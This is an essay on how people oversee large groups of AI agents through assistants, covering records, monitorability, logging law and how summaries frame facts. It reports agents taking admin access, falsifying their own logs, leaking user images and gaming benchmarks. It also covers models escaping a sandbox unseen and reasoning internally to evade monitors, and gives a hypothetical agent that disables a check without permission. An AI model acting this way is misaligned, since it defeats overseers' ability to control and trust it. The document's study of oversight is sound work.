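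Greenblatt expects the problem to get worse because he thinks agents' ability to pursue large, unwanted projects is growing faster than assistants' ability to explain them. He lists four things that made this case easier than future ones may be. The agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language. They were fewer and did less than he expects of agents in later incidents. They were not, in general, much more capable than people. And there was no strong reason to suspect the assistants of sabotage. His forecast is an informed judgement based largely on one difficult case, without measurements of either trend.

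Cotra's account is slightly more hopeful. The investigators used the same model throughout, and its work became far more useful once they had nearly all the transcripts and could link them to the messages. By then they had also improved their methods and could process more text, so fuller records don't explain all of the improvement. Still, the improvement suggests that a company could get better answers from its existing assistants by keeping complete records that are easy to connect.

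The three investigators lacked some advantages that an ordinary overseer would have. They were outsiders with six days to learn how OpenAI's systems worked, and they had to reconstruct times that a company could have stored. But they were much better placed in other ways, because they were experts with $400,000 to spend on analysis, the attack was over, and they knew from the start that something had gone badly wrong.

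OpenAI's own staff had faced the problem without that last advantage. Earlier agents had used the software repository as a message board, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security investigation and learned that agents had gained administrator access to the repository. On 6 July it moved to a fresh copy, which wiped the messages. Two days later, new agents started the message board that led to the attack. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, takes OpenAI's report to mean that the staff who handled the outage did not know how extensively the earlier agents had been communicating.

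## Whether people know what to ask

If Patel is right about the 4 July outage, OpenAI's staff learned about the agents' access to the repository but not about the extent of their messages. Someone who asks how agents got into a system can get an accurate and complete answer without learning about the messages.

Unknown unknowns are things that matter but that the overseer doesn't know to ask about. A correct answer can leave them out, because it only has to cover what was asked. Suppose an overseer asks every morning whether any agent used a password that nobody had given it. On Monday night, one agent does so twice, and nothing else goes wrong. On Tuesday night, the same thing happens, but another agent also deletes the only backup of the customer database. The overseer gets the same correct answer after both nights. A more accurate assistant wouldn't help, because the overseer asked only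 about passwords.

A broad question such as "Did anything go wrong?" would cover more than a specific one. But if the overseer hasn't defined what counts as going wrong, the assistant will decide.

### Lawyers who thought they had found 75%

People can also miss most of the answer to a question they did think to ask. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested STAIRS, an IBM program that searched documents for words and combinations of words. Lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit were using it to search just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages.

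Two of the lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned these into searches. The lawyers judged the results and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. Work on a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the searches had found more than 75% of the relevant documents, the share the lawyers had said they needed for the defence. Blair and Maron measured recall for 40 of the requests. On average, the searches had found 20% of the relevant documents, with a range from 3% to 79%.

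To calculate recall, Blair and Maron had to estimate how many relevant documents the lawyers' searches had missed. They drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved material that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. A random sample of the whole database would have been of little use, because for most requests fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant. The lawyers judged the samples without knowing that their own searches hadn't produced them.

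Suppose a search finds 40 relevant documents. Blair and Maron then choose a set of 1,000 documents that the search did not retrieve but that seems likely to include relevant ones. They sample 100 of these, and the lawyer judges 16 to be relevant, which suggests that the set contains about 160 relevant documents. Sampling error aside, the search therefore found at most 40 of 200 relevant documents, or 20%, since there may be more outside the set.

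The lawyers had little chance of noticing the gap. On average, 79% of the documents they received were relevant, so the results looked good and gave no sign of what was missing. The lawyers knew the case, but they couldn't remember all 350,000 pages. They were excellent at recognising important documents when they saw them, and their judgements hardly changed when Blair and Maron gave them some of the same documents again without telling them. But when they did the searching themselves, on five requests, their average recall was 15%, against 11% for the paralegals, a difference small enough to be chance.

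Most of the missing documents used words that nobody had thought to search for. People who might have been to blame for an accident called it an "unfortunate situation", and the minutes of one meeting about it opened with "We all know why we're here". In another case the lawyers had searched for "trap correction". Blair and Maron found documents that used "wire warp" for the same thing, and others that used "shunt correction system". They then came across the name of the inventor, who called it the "Roman circle method". People who had tested it in another city called it the "air truck". This search took more than 40 hours, and they stopped only because they had run out of time.

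A language model that reads every document would avoid much of this trouble, because it can recognise a reference to an accident in a text that never uses the word. It could also trace the terms from "trap correction" to "air truck" in minutes. Each document in the study supplied the term that led to the next, which supports the optimists' view that follow-up questions will lead people to what matters.

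But assistants often start with a structured query to reduce the number of transcripts they have to read, and that query can miss relevant transcripts, just as a text search can. Earlier tests of text search gave encouraging results on collections of a few hundred documents, but in a large collection a single word can return thousands, so people add a second word to get a manageable number. If 70% of the relevant documents contain the first word and 60% contain the second, and the two occur independently, only 42% contain both. An overseer whose question returns 4,000 transcripts will be tempted to narrow it in the same way.

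Blair and Maron's study shows that people can be badly wrong about how complete an answer is. It can't show how often people fail to think of a question, because the lawyers in it had asked about the right things. Its method also offers a partial remedy, since an overseer can judge a random sample of what the assistant did not return. The Hugging Face investigators similarly sampled messages and discovered how incomplete their first set of transcripts was.

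### Intelligence analysts and the Ariane failure

Intelligence analysis is a closer precedent for overseeing agents. Analysts receive far more reports than they can read, often on unfamiliar subjects, and part of their job is to prevent surprises.

In *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001) watched ten professional analysts investigate the explosion of the first Ariane 5 rocket, about 30 seconds after lift-off in June 1996. The rocket's software, reused from a slower rocket, could not handle a number as large as the new rocket's horizontal speed. The analysts had between 7 and 30 years' experience, but none had been following the programme. They used keyword search on about 2,000 documents, most of them on the subject, to explain when the accident happened, why, and what its immediate effects were. The researchers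 left out two analysts, one who investigated a different satellite failure and one who wouldn't work without a printer.

The remaining eight each opened between 4 and 29 documents and relied mainly on one to four of them. The researchers had marked nine documents as especially informative. No analyst opened more than five of the nine, three opened none, and none of the eight knew what they had missed. The researchers also compared each analyst's spoken briefing with a list of 20 points about the accident, and the briefings left out about nine of the points on average. Three analysts made a total of six false statements.

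| Analysts who | Average time | Documents read, on average | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| relied on at least one of the nine best documents (4 people) | 78 minutes | 22 | 0 |
| relied on none of them (4 people) | 32 minutes | 7 | 6 |

Patterson and colleagues think persistence made the difference. They considered nine other explanations, including search skill and subject knowledge, and found little support for them. The study had only eight people and no controlled comparison, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

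The individual errors are more instructive than the averages. One analyst reported that the scientific mission aboard the rocket would end. That was expected the day after the accident, but later articles reported plans to rebuild all four of the mission's satellites. The analyst had opened seven documents, looked at the other titles and stopped, explaining that "it doesn't look like anybody will have any different opinions". Another analyst stated that insurance would cover the loss of the satellites, a claim that came from none of the documents the analyst had opened. These satellites were too unusual to be insured, though satellites often are.

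An assistant that had read all 2,000 documents could have corrected both mistakes if someone had asked. The first analyst had no reason to ask because there was no sign that the plans had changed, and the second thought the answer was obvious. People who oversee agents will make similar assumptions, for instance that agents working on separate jobs can't contact one another.

### How a first impression limits later questions

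*The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology* (Pirolli and Card) treats intelligence analysis as a form of sensemaking. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) describes the analysis as two connected loops. In the foraging loop, analysts search for information, filter it, read it and extract what they need. In the sensemaking loop, they build an explanation and revise it until it fits the evidence. A theory can lead an analyst to look for particular evidence, and unexpected evidence can suggest a new theory.

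An overseer who works through an assistant delegates most of the foraging (finding evidence) but still does the sensemaking (interpreting it). This saves a lot of time, but it may make the overseer less likely to form new theories from the evidence. For example, someone reading a transcript to find a password may notice a strange message three lines further down. If an assistant does the reading and answers only the question about passwords, the overseer won't learn of the message unless the assistant also reports it.

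The overseer's first theory affects what they ask next. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles first written for CIA analysts, describes an experiment in which people watched blurred pictures of ordinary things, such as a fire hydrant, slowly come into focus. People who started with the blurriest versions needed a sharper picture to recognize the object than the others did. Heuer's explanation is that people guess early and fit what they see afterwards to the guess, because it takes more evidence to overturn an impression than to form one. If an assistant's first answer blames a night's delays on a network fault, the overseer's next questions will probably be about the network.

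Heuer's remedy was to list several explanations at the start and look for evidence against each. Pirolli cites an experiment in which everyone tended to favour evidence for what they already believed, but people who used this method distorted the evidence less, though the benefit was smaller for experts. Pirolli also tested a group version, in which groups whose members started with different views were less biased than like-minded groups, but no less biased than people working alone. This is an easy precaution, since an assistant could list rival explanations in seconds, but it helps only with something the overseer has already noticed and wants to explain.

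### Why it is hard to pick out what matters

Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998) tried to explain in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* why each new generation of tools had left people with too much data. In their view, no piece of data is important in itself. During the 1997 civil war in Zaire, many reports stated only that a town had fallen to the rebels, but each town mattered for a different reason. The fall of Kisangani showed that the rebels could beat government forces, the fall of Lubumbashi mattered for control of mineral resources, and the fall of Kasindi showed that Uganda had crossed the border. Early reports about a minor opposition figure named Kabila became significant only after he emerged as the rebels' leader.

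A filter that keeps only the important items in agents' records must predict which items will become important later. For example, a note about where an agent stored a file is trivial at first but becomes important if another agent deletes the folder.

Woods and colleagues described using software to pick out what matters as a "finesse", a way around the difficulty. They pointed to diagnostic programs of the mid-1980s that investigated every change in a stream of sensor readings and quickly bogged down. This part of their argument is weaker now, because language models can take far more context into account than those programs could, but it still holds for context that isn't in the records. If a customer threatened to leave last week, a two-minute failure on that customer's account may be the most important event of the night, but an assistant can't work that out from the agents' transcripts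 alone.

They also proposed testing any such tool by whether it helps people notice more than they were looking for or expecting. An assistant that answers only the question asked fails this test, however good the answer is.

### Looking without being asked

Optimists reply that an assistant doesn't have to wait for a question. It can read everything first and tell the overseer what is there.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, which Anthropic built to learn what people used Claude for. A model summarises each conversation. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers. A model names the groups and arranges them under broader headings. Nobody has to supply the categories in advance. In one case the grouping exposed a network of accounts that used similar prompts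 to produce spam for search engines. None of the individual conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so checking them one at a time would have missed the network.

A year later, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used AI to read the logs of agents for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a project that compares agents across many tests. They had collected 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. They found behaviour that nobody had reported before. Some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and some misused credit cards while booking flights. An overseer who didn't foresee the credit card misuse could still find something like it by asking a broad question, such as whether an agent did anything the customer would object to.

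Current tools include this kind of open search. Transluce suggests asking Docent to "identify the main failure modes" that explain an agent's poor results. That request doesn't specify a particular fault, but it assumes there was a failure, so Docent might never mention the helper that renewed the certificate.

The Insights Generator goes further, because its scouts read samples of transcripts and propose explanations. Manglik and colleagues argue that methods that sort failures into a fixed list of types cannot find a type that isn't on the list. They add that a fault confined to one kind of task may be too small to shift the overall score, so people who watch only scores will miss it unless they already know to look. When a model compared reports side by side, those based on statistical methods, including clustering of features people had chosen, won none of 48 rounds against the Insights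 Generator's reports.

That result shows which report a model preferred, which is weak evidence about whether either report found what mattered. Manglik and colleagues also measured how much each report covered, but they built the reference list by pooling the findings of the systems they were comparing. Anything that every system missed is not on the list, so missing it doesn't lower any system's score. They acknowledge that the measure isn't independent. Blair and Maron avoided this problem by searching the documents that the lawyers' searches had not returned.

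### What automatic discovery can miss

The model groups transcripts by what their summaries say, so whoever decides what the summaries should cover limits what the groups can reveal. If the certificate helper's transcript is summarised as "renewed an expired certificate", it is grouped with those of all the agents that renewed certificates properly. If the summaries described how each agent got access, the same transcript would be grouped with cases of stolen passwords.

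Rare events don't get their own group. If software sorts 1,000 transcripts into 20 groups, the average group has 50 members. If only one agent deleted a backup, its transcript goes into the most similar group, perhaps "database maintenance", and the group's name describes what the other 49 agents did. Clio also left out very small groups to protect users' privacy. A company that studies its own agents could drop that rule, but it would still have to notice a group with only one transcript.

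Scouts that read only samples can miss a rare event by chance, just as a person can. Testing theories on every transcript doesn't help if no scout has proposed the right one.

An assistant could instead read every transcript in full and list whatever looks unusual, but for a large system that list would be very long. If each of 1,000 agents takes 500 steps and 1% of the steps are unusual, the list has 5,000 entries, nearly all of them harmless. The assistant again has to know what matters to pick out the ten that deserve an overseer's time, or the one that justifies interrupting the overseer. The Hugging Face investigators had this problem when they asked an assistant for anything interesting.

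The successes so far mostly involve recurring behaviour. The spam network consisted of many accounts, and the silent errors the Insights Generator found in Python programs appeared in 94 transcripts. Assistants can probably show overseers unexpected behaviour that is common to many agents. None of these studies measured how often an assistant finds something important that one agent did only once.

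### An experiment with planted events

Researchers could measure this by planting events in the records of 1,000 agents doing ordinary work. Manglik and colleagues mention an existing benchmark that hides findings in data for a system to discover, but researchers still lack a test that includes the overseer.

Some of the planted events should involve one agent, some ten and some a hundred. Half should be kinds that people commonly ask about, such as password misuse, and half kinds they don't. The researchers would randomly give some overseers only search tools, others an assistant that answers their questions, and others an assistant that also lists things nobody asked about. For comparison, they would score that last assistant's list with no overseer involved. Each overseer would have one working day, then report what mattered and estimate what share of the important events they had found.

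People's estimates of how much they have found matter as much as how much they actually find. Blair and Maron's lawyers would have been in much less danger if they had known they had found only 20% of the relevant documents, because they could have kept searching. To distinguish a detection rate of 20% from one of 40%, researchers would need about 80 independent attempts in each condition, which is expensive but feasible. Blair and Maron's test took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

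If overseers who could only ask questions missed more unfamiliar events than overseers with search tools, that would mean asking had narrowed their attention. If the list that overseers receive without asking showed what ten or a hundred agents had done but not what one had done, overseers could use it to find patterns but would need some other protection against single harmful acts. If the list alone did as well as an overseer with both the list and the assistant, the overseer's questions would not be improving detection.

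One weakness is that researchers can plant only what they can imagine. They could reduce this weakness by copying events that surprised the people in charge at the time, such as agents' use of a software repository as a message board, as long as the assistant hadn't learned about those events in training. They should also have people read some of the original transcripts in full. Real records contain oddities that nobody planted, and an overseer who reports one should get credit.

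## Whether the stored records contain the answer

Even a well-chosen question can't be answered reliably if nobody recorded the necessary facts. Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed, and they discuss it using the term "observability", which they borrowed from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines.

### What a system's outputs can reveal

Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kálmán called a system observable if someone who watches its outputs for a while can work out its internal state. For example, the state of a car moving along a straight road at constant speed consists of its position and speed. Someone who receives the car's position every second can work out its speed by subtracting one reading from the next. But no one can work out its position from speed readings alone, because a car one kilometre further along would produce the same readings.

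Kálmán's general test uses matrices. If the state *x* contains *n* numbers and becomes *Ax* after each second, and the reading is *Cx*, the test stacks the rows of *C*, *CA*, *CA*² and so on up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹. The system is observable if *n* of these rows are independent. For the car, position readings give (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are independent. Speed readings give (0, 1) twice, which is only one independent row.

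If two different histories would have left identical agent records, no reader can tell from those records which one happened. For instance, if nobody stored permissions, a helper that was allowed to use the old password and one that wasn't could leave identical transcripts. A more capable assistant would still have to guess, or admit that the records don't contain the answer.

Engineers use the word "observability" more loosely. Charity Majors, a co-founder of the software company Honeycomb, helped to popularise it in the 2010s for the ability to ask new questions about a running system without first adding code to answer them. Ordinary monitoring checks for failures that engineers have foreseen, such as a full disk. Observability is for failures that nobody foresaw, so engineers have to record details before they know how they will use them. An overseer's question may depend on details that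 a program had to save months earlier.

### Following one request through many programs

When a customer clicks "pay", the request may pass through a dozen programs on different machines. Distributed tracing links the records of these programs, just as a trace of several agents' work links the agents' records. The first program gives the request an identifier, and each program passes it on with every call, so that other software can later rebuild the request's whole path.

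A company may still lack the trace it needs, because keeping every trace is expensive. If it keeps a random 1% and a fault affects 20 requests in a million, it has only about an 18% chance of keeping any of those 20. Some companies wait until a request has finished and keep only the slow and failed ones. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it would discard a job like the certificate renewal, which succeeded.

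Traces can also break. If one program leaves a job in a queue and another picks it up an hour later without the trace identifier, the records show two unrelated pieces of work.

Even complete traces can leave the cause of a failure unclear. Suppose a shop's payment program and its reporting program use the same database, which accepts 100 connections at a time. A large report takes up all 100, and payments fail after waiting 30 seconds for a connection. The trace of each failed payment shows the wait but has no link to the report, because neither program called the other. The report's trace looks normal. To find the cause, someone has to notice that the report was running when the payments failed, and then check how many connections each program held, which may not have been recorded.

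OpenRCA, a benchmark from 2025, tested whether AI could find the causes of real software failures. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), it contains 335 failures and 68 gigabytes of logs, measurements and traces, and the best model solved about 11% of the cases, even with an agent built for the task. There are about 200 megabytes of data, or roughly 50 million tokens, per failure, so a model could not read everything. Current models are much stronger, so that score is a poor guide to what they can do.

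Some of the difficulty lay in reasoning. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available models on OpenRCA and a second collection of system failures, and examined the models' reasoning as well as their answers. It identified 16 common kinds of reasoning failure, which better models can fix. But a wrong answer on such a test may also mean that the data did not contain the cause. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking experienced engineers to diagnose the same system failures from the same data, without access to the live system.

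### What agents' records leave out

MongoDB's *Agent Observability* (2026) distinguishes the requests a web service handles from the decisions an agent makes. An engineer can learn a lot about a failed request from an error code and a time. To reconstruct a decision, an overseer needs to know which agent made it, what that agent knew, what it was allowed to do and why it chose as it did.

Records often fail on the first of these. In October 2026 an opinion piece in MIT Technology Review cited a study of the four most widely used agent frameworks, the ready-made software that developers build agents with. Le Fil IA's *Il faut d'urgence surveiller en temps réel les actions des agents d'IA* (2026), an AI-written French summary of the piece, reports that the frameworks lacked persistent agent identifiers and records of which people approved which tasks. The piece compares this to a bank whose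 thousand employees can all open customers' accounts but get new badges every day.

A permanent identifier is harder to design for an agent than for a bank clerk. An agent may restart from a saved point, pass its notes to a fresh copy of itself, or continue on a newer model. Someone has to decide whether it is still the same agent before an assistant can answer "Has this agent done this before?" In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that several groups at a recent internet standards meeting were still working on how to identify agents. Flanagan also asks what such identities reveal about the people the agents work for. If a person's agent uses the same identifier everywhere, that identifier can also be used to track the person.

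Agent systems often lack records of approvals, even when the approval step works. LangGraph, a popular framework, can pause an agent until a person responds, but *Right to History* (2026) argues that the pause leaves no history that an outsider could verify. Similarly, *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that dashboards of an agent's instructions and tool use show that something happened but not who was responsible if they omit approvals, the requester's identity, and protection against tampering.

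A recorded "yes" would not be enough either. Suppose a manager approved the request "renew the certificate", and the helper then used the old password. To judge whether the manager had authorised using the password, the overseer needs the exact wording of the request, what else was on the manager's screen, and the time of the approval.

The world outside the agent also changes. One of the purchasing agents might order a year's supply of gloves because a supplier's website shows them at half price, and the price might be back to normal by the time the overseer asks about the order. If the harness stored the page's address but not its contents, the overseer can't tell whether the discount was real or the agent invented it. Partly for this reason, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep more than activity logs. Investigators may also need documents about the system,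 access to it, and information about the tools the agent used.

Even the full history may not be enough to answer questions about what would have happened under a different rule. *agent-risk* (2026) examined when a company can use old logs to approve a change to its agents. In tests with agents that typed commands to a computer, the logs alone were not enough to decide on either of two proposed checks on retries. They were enough to resolve some individual cases, so the researchers reran only the others and reached both decisions with half as many calls to the agent as a full live test would have needed. This method works only if nothing else changes and the agents don't adjust their behaviour because they expect the new check.

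### Actions that an agent does not report

Much of what an overseer reads comes from the agent or from software that works closely with it. Suppose an agent runs a setup program, and the transcript records only the command and the reply "Finished". The program might have opened forty files and contacted three outside computers, but an assistant that read the whole transcript would find no record of this.

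*AgentSpy* (2026) proposes recording agents' actions at the level of the operating system. Its software records every program that starts, every file a program opens and every outside computer it contacts, whether the agent acted directly or through a script. These records don't depend on the agent's honesty, which matters because agents sometimes falsify their own entries, as some did in the Hugging Face incident. An overseer could have an assistant compare these records with the agent's own entries and list every action that appears in only one.

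But system-level records reveal little about why an agent acted. They would show that the certificate helper opened an old configuration file and then contacted the certificate service, but not its explanation of why that seemed acceptable. Wang and colleagues distinguish logging built into an agent's own software, which can capture plans and reasons, from logging at its boundary with other systems, which can show what reached the outside world. An overseer who wants to know both what happened and why needs both kinds of log and a way to match them.

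*Soei* (2026) used 45 real sessions with coding agents to measure how far ordinary records fall short. More than half of the tasks in which agents had edited code and marked the work complete had no proof that it was done. A method that inferred handovers between agents from timing alone found only a quarter of the real ones. A limit on how much history to keep removed the longest sessions, which held half of the evidence.

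The same study found that raw logs routinely contained passwords and similar secrets. It recommends removing these before storage, which is good security practice but could destroy the answer to the overseer's question about passwords. If the software replaces every password with the word "removed", nobody can tell whether the password the helper used was the one in the old file. Replacing each password with its own code, the same one every time, would hide the password but still show whether the two matched.

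### Reasoning that an agent never writes down

For now, an agent's written reasoning is often the only evidence of its purpose. An agent might delete a file to tidy up or to hide a mistake, and the command would be the same. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In the spring, UK AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), based partly on 25 interviews with experts, had warned that monitorability was likely to decline unless developers acted to preserve it.

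The report describes written reasoning as the most informative signal available to monitors. Watching actions alone provides minimal oversight, which is adequate when harmful actions are easy to recognize. The report lists more than twenty ways in which current oversight could get worse, some of which depend on new designs. Today's agents mostly store their memories and send their messages as text, but future ones might use lists of numbers that no person can read. A model could also do most of its reasoning internally, without putting it into text. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will take over.

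A model can also come to write down less of its reasoning without any change in design. Models do a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a hard problem it helps to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. As a model gets better, it can do more before it has to write anything. UK AISI measured this with mathematics problems that models had to answer without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The best model tested earlier had solved only problems that would take such a student six minutes.

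Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. When UK AISI told models to leave a particular subject out of their reasoning, recent models did this more successfully than older ones, but still had difficulty doing it over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often agents leave things out without being told to.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the two abilities to different parts of training. Models that are better at predicting text can reason more without writing the reasoning down, and some design changes have the same effect. Training by trial and error can increase a model's control over its written reasoning, as can training on text that other models wrote. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expects more intelligent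 models to be harder to monitor through what they write.

If written reasoning fades, overseers will have to rely more on actions. UK AISI also tested this by having models try to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

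*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concluded in December that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. This is good evidence of a trend, but today's transcripts are still useful. A mathematics problem that takes a student 40 minutes is small compared with a job that occupies a thousand agents for a day, and agents on such a job still have to write plans, divide up the work and leave notes for one another. Small decisions, such as whether to try an old password, are the most likely to disappear from the text.

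An earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), suggests two ways to learn more from a model's written reasoning. A developer can replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can match the larger one's abilities and is easier to monitor, though it costs more to run. A monitor can also ask a model follow-up questions and read the reasoning behind its replies. An overseer could question the worker agents' model this way only while it was still available. The Hugging Face investigators could not question the unreleased model behind most of the agents they studied.

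Overseers may not notice the loss. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* points out that nobody routinely tracks many of the properties oversight depends on. Suppose an assistant reports that agents considered deceiving someone in 2% of this year's transcripts, down from 4% last year. The agents may have become more honest, or they may be writing down less of their reasoning. The company could find out more by regularly testing its models on problems they must solve without writing out their working, as UK AISI does, and reporting those results alongside the percentage.

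### What the law requires companies to keep

The European Union's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, in deciding who gets credit, and as a safety component of certain products. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
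|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, and for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, and for at least six months |

Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month period. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

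Article 12 requires logs to cover events that help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. It doesn't mention an agent's reasoning or its permissions. It is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. Their logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. That last item is close to the approval record that agent frameworks often lack, but the Act requires it only for these systems.

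These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, the duties will not apply to many agent systems. A team of agents that writes ordinary software is generally not high-risk. The Act also exempts most testing done before a product goes on the market, so the duties would probably not apply to an internal exercise like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

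The phrase "under its control" matters for agents because several companies may each hold part of the record. When a bank's agent checks a new customer, the bank may have the result, a model company may have the reasoning, and a credit agency may have the data the agent looked up. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) uses a similar example and notes that these companies don't share their records. Even if each company meets its legal duty, the bank's assistant may lack the passage that explains why the agent rejected a customer.

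A company can also fail to keep records it meant to keep. In November 2025 OpenAI split a large program into smaller ones and left out a setting in one of them. For about three months, that program dropped entries from the audit logs that business customers use to see who has created access keys, added users or changed projects. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring that should have caught this, and OpenAI had no alarm for a fall in the number of entries. OpenAI learned of the problem from a customer in February 2026.

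OpenAI could reconstruct many of the events from other data, but the details of who carried them out are permanently lost. If someone had asked an assistant in January whether anyone had created a suspicious access key, it could have searched the log correctly, found nothing and said so. OpenAI has since added alarms for unexpected drops in the number of log entries and begun to store this kind of detail in a second place. An assistant could also check for drops before each answer by comparing the number of entries with the usual number for that time of day.

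### Incidents that surfaced months later

Incidents can go unnoticed even at a company that keeps extensive records, as OpenAI does. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing its agents' past activity, and by July 2026 it had found further incidents, according to Reuters as cited by Calcalist. One of Reuters's sources called them limited and said that none of the agents appeared to have left OpenAI's own network.

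In mid-September, OpenAI published reports on six more incidents, the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On 25 September, it disclosed that its agents had posted more than 50 images from ChatGPT users online, along with dozens of incidents that involved other organisations (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). In October, it disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", but according to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*), it did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

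Some of that delay may have been between discovery and disclosure. Still, a company that finds an old incident in a review usually had some record of it all along. During those months, an overseer with access to the records and a good assistant might have found the incident by asking the right question. The review is therefore evidence that keeping logs is not enough for understanding, and mild evidence for the hopeful view that the answers are often in the records. It can't show how many incidents left no record.

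Unread records and missing records need different remedies. A company can run a better assistant on old transcripts next year, but it can't go back to record who approved a payment or what a web page showed when an agent read it. This counts against part of Srikumar and Nguyen's advice. They argue that logging every step of every agent is impractical, and that companies should record selectively and concentrate on high-stakes uses.

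Their concern about cost is more convincing for analysis than for storage. The 6 billion tokens that agents wrote in the first Fermat project would take up about 24 gigabytes as plain text, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Even if the files and results the agents read were a hundred times larger, they would fit on one large hard drive. A company could store all of that and pay for close analysis of only the riskiest part. The better reason to keep less is that transcripts contain customers' private information and working passwords. A bank might therefore delete most transcripts after six months but keep a permanent record of which agent acted, what it was permitted to do and who approved it.

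## How summaries frame and omit

The overseer usually reads an assistant's summary of the records, even when the records themselves contain the answer. A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because whoever writes it chooses which facts to include, which to put first and what to call them.

Suppose a company has an agent copy 40,000 customer records to a new database overnight. A slow built-in check compares each copy with the original. After 9,000 records, the agent switches the check off without permission. It copies the rest, then compares 500 randomly chosen copies with the originals, and all of them match. Twelve records fail to copy, all from customers with open complaints, and the agent lists them for a person to enter by hand. It finishes two hours early. In the morning, the overseer must decide whether the agent should copy another 400,000 records that night.

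An assistant could summarise the job like this:

> The agent copied 39,988 of 40,000 customer records and finished two hours early. To save time, it replaced a slow check with a comparison of 500 random records, all of which matched the originals. It listed the 12 records it had not copied for a person to enter by hand.

Or like this:

> The agent switched off a data check without permission and copied nearly 31,000 customer records while it was off. It later compared only 500 records with the originals. Twelve records are missing from the new database, all from customers with open complaints.

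The first summary will probably lead the overseer to approve the next job, and the second to stop the agent. Someone who compared either summary with the transcript, sentence by sentence, would find no error.

The first summary leaves out the missing permission and the complaints, while the second leaves out that all 500 records matched. Each opens with the fact that best suits its conclusion. "Replaced a slow check" and "switched off a data check" describe the same act, and the word "only" makes 500 sound like too few. The first summary also omits that even if 500 random records all match, up to about 0.6% of the copies, or 240 records, could still be damaged. An overseer who knew all of this might choose an option that appears in neither summary, such as letting the agent continue with the check locked on.

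### Wording and the way people choose

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave the classic evidence that wording alone can change a decision. They asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students were given the same options described as deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of these students chose the certain option.

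Splitting a decision in two can have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices on the same page, and 73% took a sure gain of $240 in the first and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 in the second. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The other two options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better either way. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined options to 86 other people, all of them chose the better pair. An overseer who gets a separate report on each agent's request could make the same mistake.

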